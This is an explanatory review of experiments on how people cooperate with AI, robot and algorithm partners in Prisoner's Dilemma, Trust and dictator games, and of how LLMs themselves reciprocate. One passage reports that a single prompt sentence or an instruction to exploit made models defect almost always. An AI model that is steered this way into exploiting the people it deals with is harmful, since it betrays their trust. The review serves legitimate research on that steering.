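All five models would usually or always have retaliated against a first defection, so believed reciprocity, r, should be 1 for four of them and 0.74 for Llama. But the threat of retaliation was much weaker with some models than with others. After a partner exploited it, Claude Sonnet 4 defected for one round, then cooperated again once both had defected. A player who always defected would therefore earn 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3, the same as steady cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any chance that the game will end makes defecting slightly better.

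How long the partner retaliates can thus matter as much as whether it retaliates. The earlier calculation of when defecting earns more than cooperating left this out by assuming that the partner reacts only to the player's last move. With the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos used, a persistent defector would expect 141 points against Claude Sonnet 4's strategy, compared with 150 for cooperating throughout. That strategy would deter a selfish player in their game but not in Pal and colleagues' game.

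A single sentence in the prompt could make a model defect almost always. Pal and colleagues found that "Maximize your own number of points" had this effect on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that an instruction to exploit the other player had it on all five models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked models to write aggressive strategies. Against cooperative strategies written by the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated 63% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini's less than 3%. The behavior a participant observes in an AI partner therefore depends partly on the partner's instructions.

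### Measured reciprocity in newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how 25 models responded to their partners' previous moves in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. The difference between the two columns of percentages roughly measures the models' actual reciprocity, which can be compared with what people believe about it.

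| Model | Cooperated after the partner cooperated | Cooperated after the partner defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

Someone who expected a machine not to retaliate against defection would have been badly wrong about the first four models in the table. They would have been right about GPT-5 Nano, but only because it defected whatever its partner did, so there was no cooperation to exploit. No model in the table cooperated unconditionally.

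Some of the partners were programs that always defected, so many of the cases in the third column come from long stretches of mutual defection and don't show how a model reacts to a first defection. The results for several of the larger models come from only one run against each program in each game. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation when Pal and colleagues prompted it, but it cooperated only 14% of the time after a partner's cooperation in Affonso's games. Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds and listed every previous move, while Pal and colleagues mentioned only "several rounds" and the last outcome. Either difference may help explain the gap.

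Experience with one version of a model is also a poor guide to the next. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. The companies have since replaced these models too.

In October 2026, de Melo, Feng and colleagues published *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round games against scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the other player trying. The models cooperated 91% of the time with the generous partner and 18% with the extortionate one, so they mostly did not exploit leniency, at least while more rounds remained. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always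 cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expressions.

The partner's reputation, which was only a description the researchers gave at the start, affected the models throughout. Cooperation averaged 62% with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive, even though both played the same strategies. The partner's facial expressions, shown as pictures, had no overall effect on these three models, but they had affected Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in an earlier experiment.

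A partner's identity alone seems to matter less to language models than to people. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, examined seven models that appeared to cooperate more with copies of themselves. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were as likely as a copy's to match their own.

### When people play GPT-4 without knowing it

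Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. They told participants that the opponent might be a human or an artificial agent, and asked them afterwards to guess which. One group played against the ordinary model, and the other against a version that had to predict the participant's move before choosing its own.

Both players cooperated in the same round slightly more often with the predicting version (p = 0.01), though participants' scores did not differ significantly. Since joint cooperation also depends on GPT-4's moves, the increase could come from those moves and not from any change in how people treated it.

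Participants were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. They had also played a coordination game with it, in which it was better at taking turns, and that may have influenced their guesses. When people aren't told what their partner is, its conduct can therefore affect cooperation both by showing them how it responds to them and by changing what they think it is. When the partner is a declared AI, its conduct can affect cooperation only by showing people how it responds to them.

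## What talking to the AI changes

Without messages, people have to defect to find out how an AI partner responds to defection. A chatbot can tell them in advance. It can also promise to cooperate and ask them to promise the same. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding.

Selfish players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should ignore cheap talk, because defecting earns more whatever the partner has promised. In an indefinitely repeated game, talk can matter even to selfish players, because it can help them settle on mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection.

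Talking to the AI might make people cooperate more because they trust its promise to cooperate. If the AI says it will answer defection with defection, people might instead cooperate because they believe it will. They might also feel committed to what they have said themselves, whatever they expect the AI to do.

### Seven supergames with a chatbot

Anwar and Georgalos tested the effect of talk on 234 participants at two British universities between March and June 2026. These figures come from the October version of their paper, which has more participants than the March version. Each participant played seven supergames with a continuation probability of 0.8. Every session used the same supergame lengths, which totaled 30 rounds.

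Three groups played against GPT-5.2 and were told in the instructions that their partner was an AI chatbot. The first group could not send messages. The second could chat with the AI for three minutes before the first round of each supergame, and the third could chat for two minutes before every round. The AI started each supergame with no memory of the previous ones. A fourth group played against other participants, with 40 seconds of chat before every round.

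In the table, "own cooperation" is the share of rounds in which the participant cooperated, and "joint cooperation" is the share in which both players did.

| Partner and chat | Laboratory | People | Own cooperation, first rounds | Own cooperation, all rounds | Joint cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | Birmingham | 54 | 58% | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat per supergame | Lancaster | 72 | 92% | 84% | 81% |
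| AI, chat every round | Lancaster | 54 | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat every round | Birmingham | 54 | 83% | 76% | 69% |

A single chat raised participants' cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one point. Human pairs seem to gain more from continued talk. In *Negotiating cooperation under uncertainty* (2024), whose experimental design Anwar and Georgalos adopted, Dvorak and Fehrler found that people cooperated 79% of the time after one chat and 90% with chat every round. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the later chats to make up after a defection. There was less need for this with GPT-5.2 because it rarely defected first.

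Participants' own cooperation is a better measure of whether they hold back from a machine than joint cooperation, which fails whenever either player defects and so partly measures the partner. With chat every round, joint cooperation was 14 percentage points higher with the AI than with a human (p < 0.001), but own cooperation was only 8 points higher (p = 0.051). Participants cooperated while their partner defected in under 2% of rounds with the AI and about 7% with a human. The test for joint cooperation also makes the difference look more certain than it is, because it counts each human pair twice, once for each member, as if the two results were independent.

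When cooperation with the AI broke down, the participant had usually defected first: in 99.6% of breakdowns without chat, 82% with one chat and 95% with chat every round. Cooperation broke down in 64% of supergames without chat, 27% with one chat and 32% with chat every round. Without chat, participants defected in the first round of about 42% of supergames, so roughly two-thirds of the breakdowns in this group began before the AI had made a move in that supergame.

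### Working back from choices to strategies

Two people who cooperate in every round may have different strategies. One might retaliate at the first defection, while the other might keep cooperating whatever their partner did. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how common each strategy was using strategy frequency estimation, a method that the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011.

The method starts from a list of candidate strategies. Anwar and Georgalos used six: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and T2. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates in the first round and after any round in which both players made the same move. It defects after any other round. T2 responds to a defection by defecting for two rounds, then cooperates again.

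The researchers then go through each participant's games round by round. They work out what each strategy would have done, given what had happened so far, and count how many of the participant's choices match it. Because people make mistakes, the model assumes that they depart from their strategy with some small probability g. If m of a participant's n choices match a strategy, the probability of seeing those choices from someone who uses it is

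(1 − g)^m × g^(n − m)

Suppose g is 0.1, and a participant's 30 choices match tit-for-tat 28 times and unconditional cooperation 24 times. Each extra match makes the choices 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable. Tit-for-tat has four more matches, so the choices are 9⁴ (about 6,600) times as probable under tit-for-tat as under unconditional cooperation.

The method doesn't assign each person to the best match. It multiplies each strategy's probability by the share of people assumed to use it, adds up the results for each participant, and then searches for the shares and the value of g that make the whole group's choices most probable. These were the estimated shares of participants:

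| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| T2 | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

The clearest result is that unconditional defection nearly disappeared among people who could chat. Without chat, two in five participants defected more or less throughout. This lowered their scores because GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection in that group, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the supergame ended. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, always defecting lowers a player's expected score by 45 points per supergame.

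Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The evidence for this is weaker. Unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and T2 all make the same moves until somebody defects, so only the rounds after a defection help distinguish them. With chat every round, such rounds were 28.5% of play between humans but only 16% of play with the AI, or about five rounds per participant. The difference in tit-for-tat between human and AI partners was significant (p = 0.001). The difference in unconditional cooperation was not (p = 0.062), and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 52 points.

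Even if the estimates are right, only a minority of participants used unconditional strategies with the AI. Strategies that punish a partner's first defection (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift and T2) account for 54% of participants with the AI, compared with 80% with a human.

Participants also had little chance to show whether they would retaliate, because they nearly always defected first and most of the AI's defections were punishments for that. Someone who defects once, accepts the punishment and goes back to cooperating will look like an unconditional cooperator who made one mistake, but might still have retaliated if the AI had defected unprovoked.

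A similar problem affects grim trigger, whose estimated share fell from 56% with one chat to 12% with chat every round, although people cooperated equally often in the two groups. A pair who stop cooperating and cannot talk may both keep defecting until the supergame ends, as grim trigger would. If they can talk before the next round, they can agree to resume cooperating. The participants may have been equally forgiving in both groups, but those who chatted every round had more chances to make peace.

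### What the chatbot promised and threatened

Anwar and Georgalos used a fixed set of word patterns to classify everything each player wrote in a chat, and checked the patterns against their own reading of 386 cases. The table shows how often the AI and the participants made certain kinds of statement, as a percentage of chats.

| Statement | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Participants to AI, one chat | Participants to AI, chat every round | Participants to humans, chat every round |
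|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise about one's own move | 98% | 99% | 39% | 27% | 45% |
| A threat to punish defection | 96% | 64% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Any rule for repeated play | 98% | 80% | 21% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate in almost every chat. In the group with one chat per supergame, it also nearly always warned participants that it would punish defection. About half of its chats described a strategy like tit-for-tat. Participants rarely stated rules of their own. People paired with each other typically wrote two words at a time and never threatened anyone.

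According to the paper's abstract, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. This finding mainly describes the AI, because the counts combine both speakers and the AI made nearly all of the statements. Speakers kept 94% to 98% of conditional promises, and the AI made at least 95% of these promises. The AI also made about 97% of the threats in the group that chatted every round. When speakers threatened punishment after their partner had defected in the previous round, they then defected in 54 of 108 cases.

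Some of those threats may not have been empty. After a defection, a player might threaten to switch only if it happens again, and cooperating in the current round wouldn't contradict that.

Much less is known about whether participants kept their own word to the AI. Those who chatted every round stated 26 rules that could be checked against their next move, and followed 22 of them. Anwar and Georgalos don't separately report how often participants kept the much more common promise to cooperate in the coming round. In the human pairs, people cooperated 85% of the time after making a promise and 78% when they hadn't made one.

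### Whether talk removes the machine penalty

Anwar and Georgalos find no machine penalty when people can talk to their partner. Participants cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with humans, with a 95% interval from about zero to 17 points. In the last three supergames the difference shrank to 3 points, with an interval from about 7 points less cooperation with the AI to 13 points more. That interval just includes a 7-point penalty, which is what Dvorak and colleagues found with ChatGPT in a single round.

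But they go further and write that the penalty disappears with communication. Communication can only remove a penalty that exists without it, and the experiment had no human pairs without chat to show that one did. The nearest substitute is Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, which had the same payoffs and continuation probability. Their human pairs cooperated only 26% of the time without chat, compared with 49% for people facing GPT-5.2, which on the face of it is the reverse of a machine penalty.

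The two figures aren't really comparable, as Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge. In the earlier experiment, each move had a 10% chance of counting as its opposite, which made cooperation riskier. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a selfish player had to be at least 40% sure that their partner was playing grim trigger rather than always defecting, compared with 27% in the game with GPT-5.2. The frequent defections against an AI that always opened with cooperation look like exploitation, but without a matching human group, we can't tell how many people would have treated a person the same way.

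Another problem is that the experiment used two laboratories. The Lancaster researchers ran out of participants, so the group without chat and the human pairs played in Birmingham. Both important comparisons, chat against no chat and AI against human, therefore also compare Lancaster with Birmingham. Only the comparison between one chat and repeated chat took place in a single laboratory. The universities recruited similar students, and a difference between them is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect, but it could easily explain part of an 8-point one.

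The human pairs also had only 40 seconds to talk, a third of the time given to people with an AI partner. Anwar and Georgalos gave the AI group longer to allow for delays in the chatbot's replies, but the shorter limit may partly explain why students sent each other two-word messages. A participant who faced GPT-5.2 received a promise and often a rule for the rest of the game, while one who faced another student got something like "both A?". GPT-5.2 then behaved better than most students. Participants may still have been reluctant to cooperate with a machine, but having a clearer and more reliable partner could have offset that reluctance.

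### Experiments that vary both the talk and the partner

A better test would vary both whether the partner is a human or a machine and whether the players can talk. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) had 192 people play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a human or an LLM, and let half of them communicate with their opponent.

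Talking raised the likelihood of cooperation by 88% with both human and AI partners, so it did not close the gap between them. If the 88% refers to odds, as it usually does in such analyses, a cooperation rate of 50% would rise to about 65%. Across this experiment and another, in which 100 people played 30 rounds each against a human, a simple bot and GPT, people cooperated about 10 to 15 percentage points less with the LLM than with a human.

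Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, used a partner that people could see. Students in Milan first played one round online without knowing who or what their partner was. They later met either a doctoral student or NAO, a small humanoid robot, in a laboratory and learned the result of that round. Mutual cooperation paid €6 each and mutual defection €3. If only one player defected, that player got €9 and the other got nothing.

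Unless both players had cooperated, a random draw decided whether the partner would comment on the outcome. The comment was a scripted apology, reprimand or expression of disappointment, depending on what had happened, and did not affect anyone's payoff. Then 305 students played a second round.

| Partner | Remark | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 66% | 56% |
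| Human | Yes | 64% | 74% |
| Robot | No | 65% | 38% |
| Robot | Yes | 74% | 63% |

The remark raised cooperation by 25 points with the robot and 18 points with the human, and the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. After a remark, the remaining 11-point gap between robot and human was no longer statistically significant. Maggioni and Rossignoli conclude that talk made it unimportant whether the partner was a robot or a human.

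Maggioni and Rossignoli's own analysis, however, suggests that a remark from the robot had about the same effect as one from a person, and so did little to narrow the gap in cooperation. The students who heard the robot's remark happened to be more cooperative from the start, and 74% of them had cooperated in round one, before they knew what their partner was. After adjusting for each student's first choice, Maggioni and Rossignoli find that students were about 17 percentage points less likely to cooperate with the robot than with the human after a remark, and about 18 points less likely without one.

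These two experiments had consistent results, although the partners and the kinds of talk were very different. People respond about as much to what a machine says as to what a person says, but they still cooperate less with the machine. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, since published as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, messages also did not raise cooperation with the always-cooperative agents to the level seen with people.

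### Scripted messages from a hidden machine

Experimenters can also compare talking and silent versions of the same program. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) added messages to S++, the learning algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used in their experiment on labels. S++ chooses among a set of simple strategies, many with an aim that is easy to put into words. The talking version, S#, uses a fixed list of phrases to announce the aim of the strategy it is following. It also takes its partner's proposals into account when choosing its next strategy.

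In the last of the three studies with people, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, against each other and against S#. In some conditions, the players could exchange messages from a list before each round. Across the three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#.

This is again a measure of joint cooperation, and the messages could have changed the algorithm's moves as well as the people's, since S# responds to proposals. In a game about sharing blocks, an earlier version that sent messages but ignored its partner's also did much better than a silent one, so hearing the machine's plans seems to help by itself.

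Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity, and participants thought S# was human about as often as they thought real people were. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm's messages can bring about cooperation, but not that they do so when people know an algorithm sent them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told people that S++ was a bot, but did not let it send messages.

After exchanging messages, S# usually did what it had said it would, and it rarely stopped cooperating once both players were cooperating. Many people broke agreements or defected after several rounds of cooperation, and they nearly always earned less as a result. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated almost as much as two copies of S# if they had been as honest and loyal as S#.

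### Expectation, reciprocity or commitment

The effect of chatting with GPT-5.2 is hard to explain entirely by people expecting it to cooperate more. Without chat, the AI opened with cooperation in at least 98% of supergames, so after two or three of them participants had good reason to expect it to do so again. Yet in each supergame, only 50% to 65% of participants without chat opened with cooperation, compared with 85% to 93% of those who chatted every round.

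Chat may have raised cooperation by making participants believe that the chatbot would retaliate. The chatbot threatened to do so, which spared them from having to defect to find out. Participants who couldn't chat seem to have learned this gradually. Their rate of joint cooperation rose from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three, while the groups with chat started at around 80% and stayed there. Experience therefore closed more than a third of the initial gap.

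The AI's actual conduct fits this account less well. It punished defections for only about 0.85 rounds on average when people could chat every round, compared with 2.4 rounds when they could not. If it had let half of all defections pass, as it did after its threats, a selfish player would have expected 145 points from always defecting and 150 from always cooperating, which is little deterrent. Yet people cooperated more when the AI punished them less. They may still have believed its threats, particularly since those who always cooperated never tested them.

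Talk also increases cooperation where retaliation is impossible. Niszczota and colleagues found an increase in a game with only one round, and Maggioni and Rossignoli found one in a round that was nearly always the last, though the students may not have known this. The people who responded to talk in these games must have been willing to give up some money, either because they felt bound by the conversation or because they now expected their partner to cooperate and wanted to do the same.

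Anwar and Georgalos conclude that talk with an AI works in only one way, by helping the players coordinate on mutual cooperation. That could happen through expected cooperation, believed reciprocity or both. They add that the contrast between promises and threats fits an older idea from social psychology, that discussion increases cooperation because people make promises and then feel obliged to keep them, and that this seems to hold for promises made to a machine. Commitment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Their participants made an explicit promise in only 39% of the chats before a supergame, and accepted a proposal in 38%. Even if no chat contained both, nearly a quarter contained neither, yet 92% of participants cooperated in the round that followed. (Proposing cooperation, as 46% did, may feel like a commitment too.)

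Students in the robot experiment didn't have to promise anything, so the robot's remark may have raised cooperation in another way. Maggioni and Rossignoli could not tell whether it made the robot seem more human or just reminded students that cooperating was the decent thing to do. They propose having the recorded voice that gives the instructions make the remark instead. If cooperation rose as much as it did when the robot spoke, the reminder would be enough, regardless of who or what gave it.

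An experimenter could test the parts of GPT-5.2's messages separately in the same way. One group would receive only its promise to cooperate, another the promise and the threat, and a third a request to make a promise themselves. Asking participants before and after the chat what the AI would do if they cooperated or defected would show which beliefs had changed. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask these questions, but they name measuring beliefs as the natural next step. If adding the threat to the promise made no difference, talk would be unlikely to work by making participants believe that the AI will reciprocate.

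## Guilt, culture and who receives the machine's earnings

In the 2021 Trust game, people repaid a trusting AI less than half as often as a trusting human, although neither partner could retaliate. They may have felt less guilty about cheating a machine, thought they owed a machine nothing for a favor, or thought that nobody was worse off, since a machine has no use for points.

These explanations overlap, because guilt is a feeling and the other two are reasons for not feeling it. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, a paper on how shoppers treat human and AI checkouts, proposes that people see dealing with an AI as an exchange rather than a relationship, so giving little back breaks no norm and causes no guilt.

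The explanation based on harm predicts that people will exploit a machine less when a person receives its earnings. The one based on debt predicts that they will treat machines and humans alike when neither has done them a favor. But in the dictator game, where the partner does nothing, people gave a machine less than half of what they gave a human, so a missing sense of debt can be only part of the explanation.

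### The same games in the United States and Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Japan to play the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2021 experiments. They translated the instructions, kept the payoffs the same, and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had already played. The table shows how often people cooperated.

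| Game and role | US, human | US, AI | Japan, human | Japan, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The countries differed most among second players in the Trust game. Americans repaid the AI 41 percentage points less often than the human, while people in Japan repaid it 10 points less often, a significant difference (p = 0.006). Expectations don't explain this difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, 48% of the Japanese participants expected a human to cooperate and 45% expected an AI to.

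Karpus and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that the exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 5 points more cooperation with the AI to about 27 points less. They calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed in Japan. The evidence shows that people in Japan exploit machines less than Americans do only in the Trust game. Among Prisoner's Dilemma players who expected cooperation, the difference between the countries was not significant (p = 0.33).

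Even so, the Trust result counts against the idea that people have a fixed response to machines. If everyone automatically gave less to anything that isn't human, it should not matter where they live. The AI's description and the payoffs were the same in both countries, and retaliation was impossible in both, so people's response to the label "AI" must depend on something they bring to the game, such as a belief about machines or a rule about how to treat them.

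Two countries are too few to show what causes the difference between them. The samples also came from different websites, and the Japanese data were collected in the summer of 2021, after the American data. Timing is unlikely to explain the difference, because Americans who played the Trust game during the pandemic still exploited the AI. A popular explanation is Japan's animist and Buddhist traditions, in which objects can have souls. Karpus and colleagues cite survey evidence that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to think robots can feel. But they also cite a review of 50 studies, which found that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than Westerners do.

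Another experiment found no difference between the two countries. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants believed their partner was either a person or a machine, and saw it as a face typical of one country or the other. The partner was always a program that opened with a defection and then played tit-for-tat.

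When the partner's face came from the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with supposed machines (p = 0.042). There was no gap when the face came from their own country. De Melo and Terada conclude that people treat machines as outsiders by default, and that a face from their own country can cancel this. But they analyzed the two kinds of pairing separately, and a 7-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance.

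Neither pattern varied significantly between Americans and Japanese. This conflicts less with the Trust result than it seems to, because neither experiment found a clear country difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A difference appeared only among people whose partner had already done them a favor. People have little reason to feel guilty about defecting against a program that defected first.

### What guilt ratings can show

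After the one-shot games, participants rated several emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had defected against a cooperating partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI (p = 0.038). In Japan, guilt did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. Participants there averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI, which is more than Americans averaged after exploiting a human.

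The American result agrees with earlier work, including the 2021 Reciprocity game. Yasseri and colleagues also cite *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) for the finding that people feel less guilt about exploiting machines. "Less guilt" seems more accurate than the title's claim of none, since an average of 0.7 means at least some Americans felt some guilt.

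A press release from LMU Munich, *Philosophy* (2025), reports that the researchers suggest guilt explains why people in Japan exploit machines less than Americans do. In the paper itself, the researchers call the link correlational and the explanation speculative.

People rated their guilt after they had chosen and seen the result, so a low rating could be an effect of the choice rather than its cause. Someone who exploits a machine for a reason unrelated to guilt, and then decides that it was fair enough, will report little guilt.

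The guilt ratings also come only from people who exploited their partner. In the Trust game, far fewer Americans exploited a human than an AI. Those who would have felt most guilty about exploiting a human presumably repaid instead, so the ratings leave out people whom guilt may have restrained. The ratings therefore probably understate how much guiltier Americans feel about exploiting a human than an AI.

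The countries also differed in emotions other than guilt. People in Japan who had exploited an AI felt angrier, more disappointed, less happy and less relieved than Americans who had. After mutual cooperation they gave extreme ratings as readily as Americans did, so the difference wasn't due to how they used the scale. They may have felt worse in general about doing something they disapproved of, and the disapproval might have affected their choices directly.

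Karpus and colleagues mention two other possibilities: that people in Japan care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or that they more readily imagine a person who gains or loses from the machine's results. AlphaGalileo's release *Guilt makes us more prosocial* reports that, in an experiment in 20 countries, guilt made people more generous, while shame about what others might think had little effect. This gives some reason to doubt the first possibility. An experimenter could test the second by telling participants who gets the machine's money.

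### A machine with a face or a gender

If people exploit machines because they see no feelings to hurt, they might exploit a machine less when it displays feelings. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested this in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, in which 126 people, mostly business students, played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants thought either a computer agent or another student was choosing their partner's moves. In both cases they played against the same tit-for-tat program, which opened with a defection, and saw the same animated faces.

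A partner with cooperative expressions smiled after mutual cooperation and looked guilty after exploiting the participant. A partner with competitive expressions did the reverse. When the expressions were cooperative, participants cooperated in 73% of rounds with the supposed human and 64% with the agent. When the expressions were competitive, they cooperated in 55% of rounds with the supposed human and 54% with the agent.

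De Melo and colleagues conclude that people trust and cooperate more with a human than with an agent showing the same face, but their evidence is thin. Neither the overall effect of the label (p = 0.44) nor the difference in how much the expressions mattered (p = 0.49) was significant. They rely on two separate tests, in which the cooperative expressions raised cooperation significantly with humans (p = 0.026) but not with agents (p = 0.27). One result can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different. The analysis also covers only the 84 participants who saw both joy and guilt, or about 20 per group, and a 9-point gap could easily arise by chance in groups that small.

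The larger experiment by de Melo and Terada is more informative. Among participants who saw a face from the other country, those with competitive or expressionless partners cooperated less with machines than with humans. Participants cooperated about equally with both when their partners smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them. This result would be evidence about guilt only if the expressions worked by making the machine seem able to feel. They could also have worked simply by signaling that the machine would cooperate again.

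Designers often give machines another human trait, gender. Bazazi and colleagues recruited British participants to play ten one-shot games, each with a new partner. In the last eight games, the partner had a gender label. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned by watching people play and had then chosen the gender that suited them. In reality there were no partners, and a computer picked each move at random, so differences in how people treated the partners must come from the labels.

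The last two columns of the table give exploitation and distrust as shares of all choices, with human and AI partners combined, calculated from the figures Bazazi and colleagues report.

| Partner's gender label | Cooperation, "human" | Cooperation, "AI" | Exploited | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 20% | 21% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 11% | 49% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 22% | 28% |
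| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 19% | 33% |

Bazazi and colleagues emphasize that people exploit female AIs in particular, because exploitation made up a larger share of defections against them than against any other partner. As a share of all choices, though, people exploited female partners about as often as non-binary or genderless ones. They exploited male partners less often because they trusted them less.

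The researchers also suggest that giving an AI a gender can raise cooperation with it, since the gap between humans and AIs was smaller here than in earlier experiments. But people cooperated almost exactly as much with AIs that identified with no gender as with genderless humans. Something other than gender must have narrowed the gap, perhaps the rapid succession of partners or the story that the bots learned from people and chose an identity. People did apply their expectations of men and women to machines, however, which again suggests that they don't respond to all machines in the same way.

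### Who gets the money

Participants know that a human partner keeps the money they earn, but experimenters usually don't say what happens to a machine partner's earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 left this out. The machine's earnings went to a person in only nine.

They then varied this in an experiment with 899 American decision-makers. Some played a dictator game, choosing 30 times between two ways of splitting money with a passive partner. Others made the same type of choice after the partner had made a kind or unkind first move. The machine's first moves imitated those of people.

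| Partner | Who received its earnings | Less selfish option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | No information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Sharing fell by about 6 points when a machine that earned money for a person replaced a human partner, and by another 10 to 15 points when no one received the machine's earnings. So in these games, between three-fifths and three-quarters of the total drop came from having no person who benefited, and the rest came from the partner being a machine.

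People's sense of debt also depended on who received the machine's earnings. A kind first move made them more generous to a human, and to a machine that earned for a person, but not to other machines. In the 2021 paper, the researchers suggested that people see no sacrifice to return when a machine cooperates. If a person bears the cost of the machine's cooperation, people do have a sacrifice to return.

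People who feel no obligation to a computer may also feel that it has none to them. In *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies*, people given a placebo leaned less towards tit-for-tat, and more towards unconditional cooperation, with computers than with humans. The paper's explanation is that a computer's defection doesn't feel like a breach of trust, because people don't think the computer meant anything by it.

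Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much people care about a partner who is earning less than they are. In their model, someone who is ahead values an outcome at

(1 − b) × own earnings + b × partner's earnings

On average, b was 0.35 with a human, about 0.25 with a machine that earned for a person, and close to zero with the other machines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Anwar and Georgalos used, mutual cooperation would be worth 30 to such a player, and exploiting a cooperator, who then gets nothing, would be worth (1 − b) × 37. Exploitation is therefore less attractive than mutual cooperation whenever b is above 7/37, or about 0.19.

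A player with the average concern for a human, or for a machine that earns for a person, would therefore cooperate with a cooperative partner without any threat of retaliation. If nobody receives the machine's earnings, b is about zero, and the player cooperates only if r, the believed reciprocity, is at least 0.4375. How much retaliation matters may depend on who receives the machine's earnings. People differ widely from these averages, which come from other games, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast.

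The penalty does not disappear entirely when a person receives the machine's earnings. In Dvorak and colleagues' one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated 7 points less with ChatGPT even though it played for a real person. That is close to the 6-point drop in sharing, although the games differ. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine intermediary makes the person seem more distant.

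In Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' study, people treated the agent worse than a human only when the game repeated. Having a human beneficiary also can't explain this pattern, because a person received the agent's earnings in the one-shot games too.

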